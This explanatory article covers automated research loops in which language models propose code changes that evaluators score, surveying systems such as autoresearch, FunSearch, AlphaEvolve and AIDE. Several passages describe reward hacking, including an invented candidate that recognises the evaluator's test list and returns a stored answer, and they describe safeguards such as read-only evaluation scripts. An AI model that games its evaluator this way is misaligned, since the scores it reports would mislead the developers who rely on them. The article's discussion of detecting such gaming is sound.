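# Automated research loops with language models: how search against a measured score finds what developers did not know, and how it goes wrong

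## The parts of an automated research loop

In an automated research loop, a language model proposes a change to a program, a second program measures the result, and a fixed rule determines whether to keep the change. The next cycle starts from whatever was kept. Nobody has to approve each change, so a loop can try hundreds or thousands of them in a few days. Developers use these loops to make software faster, search for mathematical objects with unusual properties, and improve how they train other AI models.

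Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository, is an automated research loop in its simplest form. It has three important files. The AI may change anything in the first, which trains a small language model, but it may not change the second, which prepares the data and computes the score. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes in plain English. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

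### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a large neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers) that predicts how a piece of text continues. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Developers train these models on a lot of code as well as prose, so the models can write working programs in the same way, or revise one pasted into the request.

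A language model on its own only outputs text. A coding agent is a model together with software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and act on the output. Willison's definition in *What is agentic engineering?* is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". When an agent proposes the changes in a research loop, it works on each change in a smaller loop of its own. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, a bare model reads one request and writes one edit without being able to test it, while an agent can run its edit, find out why it failed and repair it before handing it over.

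### One cycle with numbers

In an invented example, a developer wants to speed up a routine that sorts a list of one million numbers. The starting program takes 120 milliseconds. The developer writes an evaluator, a program that tests every version of the routine. The evaluator first runs 40 tests that compare the routine's output with correctly sorted lists, and it rejects the version if any test fails. Then it times the routine five times on the same list and returns the median time as the score, so a lower score is better.

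In the first cycle, the model gets the code, the score of 120 milliseconds and a request to make the routine faster without changing what it returns. It proposes a hybrid that switches to a simpler method with less overhead once the stretch left to sort is shorter than 16 numbers. All 40 tests pass, and the median time is 104 milliseconds. Because 104 is less than 120, the keep rule makes this candidate the new starting point. The loop logs the idea, the test result, the time and the decision to keep the candidate.

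The next candidate sorts the original list instead of a copy. Three tests fail because other code still needed the list in its old order, and the loop drops the candidate without timing it. Another candidate raises the threshold from 16 to 32 and takes 105 milliseconds. The loop drops that too, although a difference of one millisecond could easily be chance. The budget runs out after 50 candidates. The developer then has the fastest version that passed the tests and a log of 50 ideas, most of which did not work.

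Real loops need the same groundwork. Writing about speed work by Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, Willison says that a benchmarking script turns "make it faster" into something an agent can act on. He adds that the effort would have been impossible without a solid existing set of tests.

### The same parts in real loops

The loop can start from an expert's program or from one that does almost nothing. FunSearch, the system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, can begin from a function that returns the same number for every input. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) wanted software that uses an error-prone speech transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. They started their agents from a stub that never gave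 an answer. Developers also decide how much of the program the loop can change, which determines the search space, the set of all candidates the loop could produce. In FunSearch, a person usually writes the surrounding code, and the model rewrites only the function that makes the critical decisions.

Evaluators tend to combine a pass-or-fail check with a measurement, as in the sorting case. FunSearch discards any program that runs out of time or memory or returns an invalid answer, and scores the rest. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing code, and a loop that improves the tool. The loop immediately undoes any change that fails the tests, and runs the others on a benchmark of 5 to 25 programming tasks. The developers made the evaluation script read-only and took a digital fingerprint of it, so that the agent could not raise its score by editing the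 script.

Askarbekuly and colleagues used the simplest rule for choosing which changes to keep. Their loop kept a change if it improved the score and otherwise restored the previous version. Between two equally good solutions, it preferred the simpler one. The loop in *TDAD* also kept changes that left the score the same, to allow some exploration, and accepted 4 of 15 changes. Other systems maintain a population of candidates.

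The record of past attempts matters because the proposer often has no other memory. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), each iteration starts a new session of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent reads the log of earlier iterations, chooses one change, checks it against the scorer, writes up the result and commits the code. Uncommitted work does not carry over to the next session.

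Last comes the budget. Askarbekuly and colleagues allowed 30 experiments or one hour, whichever ran out first, and told the agents to stop early after about 15 experiments without progress. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, count evaluations instead of hours, since measuring a candidate is often the expensive part. If *r*ᵢ is the score of the *i*-th candidate and higher is better, the loop's result after *n* evaluations is

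*R*(*n*) = max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

This quantity never falls, however bad the later candidates are. Two loops can finish at the same *R* even if one needed a tenth as many evaluations as the other, so Yang and Cao want researchers to report the whole curve as well as its end point.

### Loss, validation data and held-out data

When the program being improved trains a machine-learning model, the score usually comes from that model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the loss. For a language model, the loss on one piece of text is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that piece before seeing it. The loss is one bit if *p* is one half and three bits if *p* is one eighth.

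Training loss is the average loss over the text the model learns from. A model can lower it by memorising that text, which isn't useful, so developers also measure the loss on validation data, text that the model never trains on. The score in Karpathy's loop is a validation loss, calculated as the total loss in bits divided by the length of the validation text in bytes. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair, because models split text into chunks of different sizes and a loss per chunk would depend on chunk size.

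Validation data helps detect when a model has memorised its training text, but it protects less well against the loop selecting candidates that fit the validation data by chance. After several hundred candidates, the ones kept are those that scored well on that particular text, and part of their lead may be chance. Developers therefore reserve held-out data for a final test and give the loop no access to the data or to scores on it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, for instance, the agent has development scores during the run, and the researchers obtain held-out scores only afterwards.

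### What the score stands in for

A loop needs a score that a computer can calculate without human help. The developers' actual goal, the intended objective, can rarely be calculated this way, so they pick a score that should correlate with it.

In the sorting example, a candidate could check whether its input is the exact list that the evaluator uses for timing and, if so, return a stored answer. For any other list, it would run the old code. This candidate would pass all 40 tests and cut the time to 2 milliseconds. Under the keep rule it would be the best candidate of the run, but it would be worthless because it is no faster on any other list. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when the score improves in a way that does not serve the objective.

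The gap can also appear without any trick. A five-minute limit favors whatever trains best in five minutes on one particular graphics processor, as Karpathy acknowledges, while a developer may care about much longer training of much larger models. A gain transfers if it persists on other data, on other models or at a larger scale, and a score from a single setting is not enough to establish that.

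Developers also don't always know their objective well enough to write it down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed subject experts who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's research loop for mathematics and algorithms. A user supplies a problem statement, a simple first program and a scoring method. The experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that a valid solution had to meet, and they found many of these only after seeing early results.

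### Where the loop came from

The cycle is much older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book of that name, keeps a population of programs, alters them at random, swaps pieces between them and breeds from the ones that score best. According to *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), it was held back partly because researchers often had to specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures the programs could contain. Random edits were also an obstacle because one wrong symbol can change everything a program does, unlike a small change to a neural network's weights, which changes its behaviour only a little.

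Automated tuning of machine-learning systems, known as AutoML, uses a similar cycle to choose the data, network design and training settings. Google, Microsoft and other laboratories had used it for years before 2026. Usually a person lists the settings and their permitted values, and a program searches for a good combination.

Lehman and colleagues replaced the random edits of genetic programming with edits from a language model, and compared the two in a small experiment. They took a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five errors in it, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. A single edit had to repair all of them. Each further error made random mutation exponentially less likely to succeed, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. A fairly small model trained on programmers' recorded edits could fix all five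 because it made several coordinated changes at once.

FunSearch applied this approach to open mathematical problems in December 2023. It rewrote a single function of ten or twenty lines, used about a million proposals, and found constructions larger than any on record. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, announced in May 2025, extended the method to whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve can rework hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of proposals, and can spend hours evaluating one candidate. Autoresearch followed in March 2026. It dropped most of the machinery and needs only an off-the-shelf coding agent, one editable file and one graphics processor.

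According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, some critics replied that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because his loop used a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". The critics have a point about the shape of the cycle. Yang and Cao compare search procedures taken from classical methods, and they locate the novelty in the proposer alone. But the proposer makes a large difference. A tuning system can only choose among the options it is given, such as the best of ten learning rates, while a language model that rewrites the file can add a missing term to a formula even if nobody listed that term as an option.

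### Three senses of "did not know"

Accounts of research loops often report that a loop found something its developers did not know. This can describe three situations, each of which requires different evidence.

Sometimes developers have overlooked something in their own work. Karpathy's loop started from a version of nanochat, a language-model training program that skilled people had tuned for months. The blogger adlrocha recounts in *Auto-research* that the agent found one group of the model's parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularisation, which is normally used to stop parameters from growing too large. Regularisation is a textbook technique, so showing the developers the line of code is enough to establish this kind of oversight.

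In other cases the result was already in the literature, but the developers had not come across it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop that improves public training programs by applying known techniques. It is often hard for an outsider to tell whether a program's developers had never heard of a technique or knew of it and had not tried it, which would be plain oversight. A literature search can show only whether the technique had been published.

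In the strongest sense, nobody knew the result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an established open problem is a clear sign that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. Equalling a record does not rule out retrieval, and a single result can be partly known and partly new. In one geometric problem over finite fields, AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional construction that Georgiev and colleagues found, on closer inspection, to be identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although they had not given the system that paper. Inside that part it differed, perhaps with a modest improvement. A result can also be new without resting on a deep idea. Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve did best on constructions that were within reach of existing methods, but for which nobody had spent the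 time to find the right combination.

A better score alone does not show which of the three groups a result belongs to. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) that it may come from a new algorithm, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. To tell these apart, someone has to check the record of the run to see which edits changed the score. Pelleriti and colleagues did this for 121 runs and found that the most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings.

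## How the next candidate is proposed and which ones are kept

Most research loops follow one of four procedures, or a mixture of them. The procedure determines what the model receives before it proposes a change and which earlier candidates it can build on. Two loops with the same model, evaluator and budget can therefore search very differently.

### Greedy keep-or-revert

A greedy loop works on a single program and keeps a change only if the score improves.

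```
best = starting program
best_score = measure(best)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = model edits best, using the log
    score = measure(candidate)
    if score is better than best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score
    write the idea, score and decision to the log
return best
```

Karpathy's autoresearch is a greedy loop. The online lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch* lists its steps. The agent edits the training file and saves the edit in Git, which stores every version of the files. It then runs the training and extracts the validation loss from the output. If the program crashed, the agent reads the last lines of the output and either tries to fix the problem or logs the crash and moves on. If the loss did not improve, the agent restores the last version it kept. So the model receives the best program so far and the log, and returns an edited program.

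This procedure gets stuck when an improvement takes two steps and the first one makes the score worse. Suppose the sorting routine from the earlier example takes 104 milliseconds. A new memory layout raises this to 110, but a further change that only works with the new layout would cut it to 80. The greedy loop discards the layout because 110 is worse than 104, so it can reach 80 only if the model makes both changes in one edit.

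How much the choice of search procedure matters depends on the task. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six procedures with the same model on 18 machine-learning tasks and expressed each gain as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. On a privacy task, the greedy loop gained 0.575 and an evolutionary search gained 0.032. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the greedy loop gained 0.003 and a tree search gained 0.113.

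### Evolutionary search with an archive

An evolutionary loop keeps many programs, including some that are not the best. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve) work this way. They can divide the programs they keep into islands, which are separate populations that rarely exchange members.

```
put the starting program on every island
repeat until the budget runs out:
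    pick an island
    parent = a program from that island, often a high-scoring one
    examples = a few other programs from the archive
    candidate = model edits parent, given examples and scores
    score = measure(candidate)
    if the candidate is valid and passes the island's keep rule:
        add it to the island
    now and then, copy good programs to neighbouring islands
return the best program on any island
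```

Unlike a greedy loop, AlphaEvolve shows the model an earlier program and its score along with the current one. In an example from Google DeepMind, the program trains an image classifier. The request contains an older version that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current version, which classified 86.2% correctly, and instructions for proposing a change. The model returns a short explanation and two find-and-replace blocks, one that adds layers to the network and one that switches to a training method that also keeps the network's weights small. AlphaEvolve applies the blocks to the current program and measures the result. It sends most requests to a fast, cheap model and some to a slower one that makes better suggestions.

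The rule for keeping candidates is usually less strict than the greedy one. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves formulas for ranking search results, gives each island a grid that sorts programs by length and by how many edits separate their text from the rest of the population. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores strictly higher than the program already there. A long, unusual program with a mediocre score can survive because it is compared only with programs of similar length and unusualness. OpenEvolve also uses this type of archive, known as MAP-Elites. According to *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), it can draw the next parent from the grid at random. Developers can also change the rule for keeping candidates. OpenEvolve's example lets a new candidate replace the one in its cell when their scores tie.

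The islands slow down the spread of any one idea. FunSearch periodically emptied its weakest islands and refilled them from the survivors (Smith, 2026, *The Little Scientist*). *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a smaller system with typical settings. It keeps 25 programs on five islands, and it picks the best program on an island as the next parent 70% of the time and explores the other 30%.

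An evolutionary search stalls when the whole archive descends from one early success. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve use islands. The grid measures the text of a program, so it can treat two programs as different because their length and wording differ, even when they do the same thing. Zou and colleagues found a related problem with OpenEvolve, which produced the most distinct kinds of code per step of the six procedures but stayed closest to the starting program. Its runs reached an average distance of 42 from the start on their measure of code similarity, while the best tree search reached 140.

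### Tree search with draft, debug and improve steps

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for machine-learning competitions, where many first attempts crash. AIDE stores every program in a tree that links each program to the versions made from it. A fixed rule picks one of three requests to send to the model. The numbers below come from *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which analysed AIDE runs of 30 programs each.

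```
repeat until the tree holds 30 programs:
    if there are fewer than 5 drafts:
        candidate = model drafts a new program
    else choose at random between debugging and improving:
        debug:   candidate = model repairs a broken program
        improve: candidate = model makes one change
                             to the best working program
    measure(candidate) and add it to the tree
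return the best program in the tree
```

If no broken program qualifies for debugging, AIDE improves a working one. If no program works, it generates another draft. It limits how many times in a row it tries to repair the same program.

The model receives one program, a short description of the data, and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores. For a repair, it also receives the error message. It returns a complete program, along with a brief plan if the program is a draft. An improvement must make exactly one change, such as a different training method, so that the new score shows the effect of that change.

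After the five drafts, AIDE is nearly as greedy as autoresearch, since it always tries to improve the best working program. If all five drafts took a poor approach, AIDE has no regular way to start again. A more advanced rule for choosing what to work on may not help much, though. *ScienceFlow* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers kept AIDE's three kinds of request but replaced its selection rule with others, including evolutionary search. The gains were marginal, and the researchers concluded that the requests were a key bottleneck.

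### An agent that plans its own experiments

The developer can also leave all of these decisions to a coding agent.

```
give the agent the task, the evaluator and the budget
repeat until the agent stops or the budget runs out:
    agent chooses an action: read, edit, run, measure or undo
    add the action and its result to the agent's history
return the best candidate measured
```

Here the model receives its own history and returns an action, which need not be a new candidate. It can use ten actions to find out why an experiment failed, or measure the same program twice because a result looks suspicious. The 2025 version of *FML-bench* ran Claude Code roughly this way, with instructions to refine its hypotheses and code one step at a time.

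The history can also cause this procedure to get stuck. Jiang and colleagues point out that the history keeps growing until it fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Smith suspects that a context full of one approach makes the model more likely to propose more of the same. Several free agents running in parallel can also settle on the same few ideas.

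Jiang and colleagues cite a comparison on 75 machine-learning competitions in which AIDE won medals in 8.7% of cases and OpenHands, a general coding agent, in 4.4%. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Later models are much better at managing long tasks, so the result may be a poor guide to how well agents like OpenHands perform now.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, which combines these approaches by running an agent inside an evolutionary loop. Vesper picks a parent from its archive and gives the agent a private copy of the code. The agent can work on the copy in any way and can consult the archive. A second agent rejects candidates that exploit the evaluator, and Vesper stores the rest, along with their scores and ideas for further work.

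### Plain sampling at the same price

These methods of proposing and selecting candidates take money and effort, and they may not work better than simply asking the model many times. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on nine mathematical problems that Google DeepMind had used for AlphaEvolve. In each problem, a program outputs a list of numbers, and the evaluator uses the list to compute a bound on a mathematical quantity.

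They compared three methods, spending 20 dollars per problem on each. The most elaborate was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. Random sampling sends the model the same request repeatedly and keeps the best result. In sequential sampling, the model writes programs in batches of 20, and each request after the first batch includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without an error. Neither kind of sampling favours high-scoring programs when generating new ones. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same problem descriptions, which contained few hints.

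| Problem (which direction is better) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
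| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling did so on 6. The sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can test many independent programs at once.

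This doesn't show that sampling could replace AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind has not said how much its results cost, and Gideoni and colleagues expect it was a lot more than 20 dollars. None of the three cheap methods got past 438 on the kissing number, which counts how many equal spheres can touch a central one, while mathematicians had reached 592 before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because the full comparison cost over 70 dollars each time. They think their conclusion holds at larger budgets too, and cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple loop kept up with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

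They found similar results on other tasks. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of ten machine-learning competitions. Both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult scheduling and routing-type problems, with 50 programs per method. When they tried designing agents, noise in the scores misled every method. In the competitions, programs written in one go almost never ran, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired each program until it worked. This means at least one part of AIDE's procedure was necessary.

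### Hints and the search space

Two changes outside the search procedure made a large difference in the same experiments.

ShinkaEvolve comes with a circle-packing prompt that contains expert advice. The prompt gives the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends a standard optimisation tool. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in 3 of 3 runs with this prompt, and in 1 of 3 with a prompt that only described the problem. Three runs per prompt is very few. If the prompt made no difference, four successes among six runs would still split this way one time in five. But when Gideoni and colleagues gave the expert prompt to the two sampling methods, both did slightly worse than without it. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to prevent errors specific to their system.

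If one system has better hints than another, comparing their results therefore partly measures the difference in hints. A difference in search space affects the comparison in the same way, and Gideoni and colleagues tested this by rewriting the uncertainty inequality.

This problem concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let *A*(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For the functions that the problem allows, *A*(*f*) and *A*(*f̂*) cannot both be very small, and the aim is to find the largest constant *C* for which

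*A*(*f*) · *A*(*f̂*) ≥ *C*

always holds. Any single function gives an upper limit on *C*, so the search looks for a function that makes the product as small as possible.

AlphaEvolve used a version of the problem from earlier human work, in which *f* is a weighted sum of four fixed polynomials, multiplied by a bell curve. The program chooses only the weights. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, which makes the product easy to calculate. Within this space, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and none improved it further.

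Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new search space contains the old one, so the best achievable bound could only stay the same or fall. This change lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the earlier search had. They also narrowed the search space for circle packing by banning circles with a radius above 0.1, and all three methods ended at 2.514, well short of their earlier results.

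For this problem, the results depended almost entirely on the choice of search space, which was the part a person had designed. The choice of search procedure made no difference.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Random sampling writes every program from scratch, while a greedy loop uses its whole budget on a single series of programs, each revised from an earlier one. Most systems can be set anywhere between the two by launching several independent runs and keeping the best result. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how this choice affects comparisons between procedures.

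Let *M*ᵢ(*t*) be the running best of run *i*, the highest score it has found after *t* iterations (Yang and Cao's *R*(*n*), for a single run).

If a developer launches *k* runs and keeps the best result, the outcome is

Best(*k*, *t*) = max(*M*₁(*t*), …, *M*ₖ(*t*)),

and the budget, counted in proposals, is

*B* = *k* · *t*.

A budget of 800 proposals could pay for four runs of 200 iterations or forty runs of 20.

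The number of runs can change which procedure looks better. Suppose procedure X scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 in four runs, while procedure Y scores 5 every time. With one run each, Y is ahead on average, 5 to 4, and X scores below 5 in three of its four runs. But X gains more from repetition. With two runs each, X's best score averages 6.3, because three of the six possible pairs of its runs include the 10, while Y's best score is still 5.

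Oved and colleagues found this pattern in real systems. They tested OpenEvolve and two related procedures, AdaEvolve and EvoX. AdaEvolve adjusts how much it explores during the run, and EvoX evolves its own rule for choosing parents along with the candidates. They ran each procedure 40 times, for 200 iterations each time, on each of three computer-systems problems and two geometry problems, using the same model throughout. They then used the logs to calculate the expected result for every smaller number of runs and iterations.

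On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places in the cloud at the lowest cost, the results were as follows, in thousandths:

| Procedure | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

EvoX ranks last when each method is run once and first when each is judged by the best of forty runs, so a paper that reported only single runs would have recommended AdaEvolve instead. The forty-run figures are also fragile. Each method was run only forty times, and because each figure is the maximum of those runs, one exceptional run can decide the order, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge.

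The best way to divide a budget into runs varied just as much. Prism is a task about scheduling work on servers that run language models. With a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best on it with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Even with the full 8,000 proposals, EvoX did best on Prism when its runs stopped after 60 iterations. Oved and colleagues have no way to predict the best division without trying many. Some of the figures for a third systems task, transaction scheduling, reflect a fault in its evaluator.

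These results also weaken the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, which used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. When results vary a lot between runs, a repeat could make the procedure look better or worse.

### Asking the agent for a hypothesis

Evolutionary loops can request a change without requiring an explanation of why it should work. Smith tested whether an agent would do better if it had to behave like a scientist. The agent had to write down a hypothesis, predict a numerical range for the score, change the code, run the test, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, a second agent received a deliberately odd new perspective on the problem and tried a different approach.

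The task was to find short DNA patterns that particular proteins attach to. The score was the probability that a program ranks a real sequence above a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The loop produced a new program, DALE, that averaged 0.842 over 132 datasets. STREME, a widely used tool, averaged 0.803 and took eleven times as long.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method explained this result, following a plan registered in advance. Smith ran ten variants of the loop, most with some part removed, ten times each, and compared their scores after 15 iterations with the best of 15 attempts by the same model, each made without access to the others.

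| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 fresh attempts | 0.846 |
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten variants failed to beat the fresh attempts. The full procedure did clearly worse than the fresh attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for. The agent's predictions were also poor. In the variants that included them, the real score fell within the predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time, and the agent was usually too optimistic. Removing the predictions did no harm.

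The minimal loop won with a prompt that contained only the problem, the instructions for using the evaluator, the starting program and the last attempt. Its lead did not carry over to the 53 datasets held back for a final test, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best fresh attempt and 0.877 for the best program from the full procedure. Three open-source evolutionary systems scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on the same test.

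Smith concludes that the loops were selecting from what the model already knew, and that the reasoning steps added nothing to the result. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one task and one model, GLM-4.7, in an experiment that could detect only fairly large differences between variants. But Smith included a comparison with fresh attempts, which most papers on research loops leave out, and without it would have credited DALE to the procedure.

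Detailed feedback may matter more than the form of the reasoning. In a loop without the scientific steps, replacing the results for each dataset with a single overall score lowered the average best result from 0.861 to 0.823. The same change did not lower it in the full scientific procedure.

### Where elaborate procedures help

Other researchers have found gains from more elaborate search. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an archive of code does not show which ideas the loop has already tried. Its system, SeaEvo, adds to existing evolutionary loops. The model diagnoses what is wrong with the parent program and describes a new strategy in words before it writes the code. SeaEvo stores the description with the program and groups similar strategies together. For inspiration, it shows the model the descriptions and scores of earlier programs instead of their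 code. Every ten rounds, a model reviews the archive and lists which strategies still produce gains, which have stopped doing so, and which the loop has barely tried.

On circle packing, this raised ShinkaEvolve's average from 2.520 to 2.630 and OpenEvolve's from 2.452 to 2.580. In a test of the parts, the loop averaged 2.502 with none of them and between 2.504 and 2.590 with one or two. The complete system averaged 2.630, and its runs varied far less than those with one or two parts.

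SeaEvo improved on ShinkaEvolve by an average of 32% across four computer-systems tasks, but without one high-scoring run on Prism, the average improvement falls to about 16%. Each task had only three runs. The high-scoring Prism run reached 78.0, while the other two must have averaged about 26.4, almost the same as ShinkaEvolve's 26.3. The gain on another task, EPLB, is more convincing because the average rose from 0.133 to 0.196 and SeaEvo's runs hardly differed from one another.

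Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, also track ideas, but use them to choose parents. A model lists the concepts that each program uses. The loop then estimates how likely a program's set of concepts *b* is among the high-scoring programs and among the low-scoring ones, and weights the program by the ratio

*w*(*b*) = *p*(*b* | high-scoring) / *p*(*b* | low-scoring).

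A program with a higher weight is more likely to become the next parent. On several geometry and combinatorics problems, choosing parents this way did better after the same number of iterations than always choosing the best program, choosing among the top five, or choosing at random. Most of the benefit came from learning which concepts to avoid.

These findings are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues, who gave every method 20 dollars per problem. SeaEvo's circle-packing runs stopped after 100 rounds and cost about 70 cents each. Sequential sampling reached a slightly better packing than SeaEvo's average, but with a much larger budget and a different model. A good procedure may reach a strong result sooner, even if plain sampling eventually catches up. This would be valuable when each measurement takes a lot of compute, for example when the evaluator trains a model for hours.

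Zou and colleagues compared six procedures, all using GPT-5.4 with 100 steps per run, and their results suggest that the type of task matters as well. The most complicated procedure, a four-stage tree search with a written journal, gained 0.193 on average, and the greedy loop gained 0.192. The other four gained less, and the lowest gain, 0.132, came from a tree search that balanced exploration against improvement in a more principled way. The choice of procedure therefore made a difference, but complexity did not reliably help. Neither the variety of the code nor the number of tokens used was related to the final result.

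Zou and colleagues think that greedy search works well when many small changes raise the score, and stalls when few do. They therefore built a procedure that starts as a greedy loop and, after a set number of steps without improvement, switches to developing several of the best earlier candidates in parallel. It gained 0.208 on average, more than any of the six other procedures. But they designed it after seeing how the others performed on the same 18 tasks, so its lead still needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

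## Why a loop can find what its developers did not know

A research loop can produce something new, even though the model writes every candidate and the developers write the evaluator, for five reasons. First, measuring a candidate provides information that neither the model nor the developers had. Second, many good results are easy to recognise even when they are hard to find. Third, a loop makes so many attempts that unlikely ideas turn up. Fourth, it keeps partial gains, so it doesn't have to get everything right at once. Fifth, the model's training data covers more fields than any team of developers has studied. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

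### Every measurement is an experiment

In the sorting example, one candidate switched to a simpler method for stretches shorter than 16 numbers, and another raised the threshold to 32. Nobody can work out the exact running times by reading the code, because they depend on the processor, the compiler and the data, though an expert might guess that the best threshold is somewhere in this range. The evaluator measures the running times by running each program. Each timing is a fact about that program on that computer that was not in the model's training data.

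Simon (1962) made a general version of this point in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He argued that people solve problems faster than they would by blind guessing because they try something and observe what happens, and because they remember what worked on similar problems. Both depend on information from the environment. In a research loop, the evaluator provides the first kind of information and the model's training provides the second.

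An evaluator can supply new information even in mathematics, where it only calculates. The coordinates of 26 circles already determine whether they overlap and what their radii add up to, and in classical information theory a calculation like this can't add information. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited computing power, computation can create information. In practice, nobody knows how good a packing is until a computer has checked it.

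A measurement helps only if the model can see the result and the result relates to the real task. Smith's first search for DNA patterns stopped after 49 runs in a row without an accepted change. The software had been deleting the evaluator's results for individual cases before the agent could read them, and the artificial test data was a poor guide to real DNA. After Smith fixed both problems and changed several other things, the first 11 experiments produced two large improvements. Smith made all the changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

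### Checking is often easier than finding

Developers can write an evaluator for a problem they can't solve, because for many problems in mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take dozens of attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much a reliable check matters. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer each of 128 mathematics questions up to 10,000 times. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the questions with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried picking a final answer without knowing the correct one, either by majority vote or by using another model to rate the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from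 any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts had produced correct answers to questions the model previously failed, but the selection methods missed almost all of them.

Even a perfect evaluator usually checks only part of what a developer wants to know. It can show that one packing is better than another, but not that a packing is the best possible. A loop can therefore break a record and still be far from the optimum.

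### Enough attempts make an unlikely idea likely

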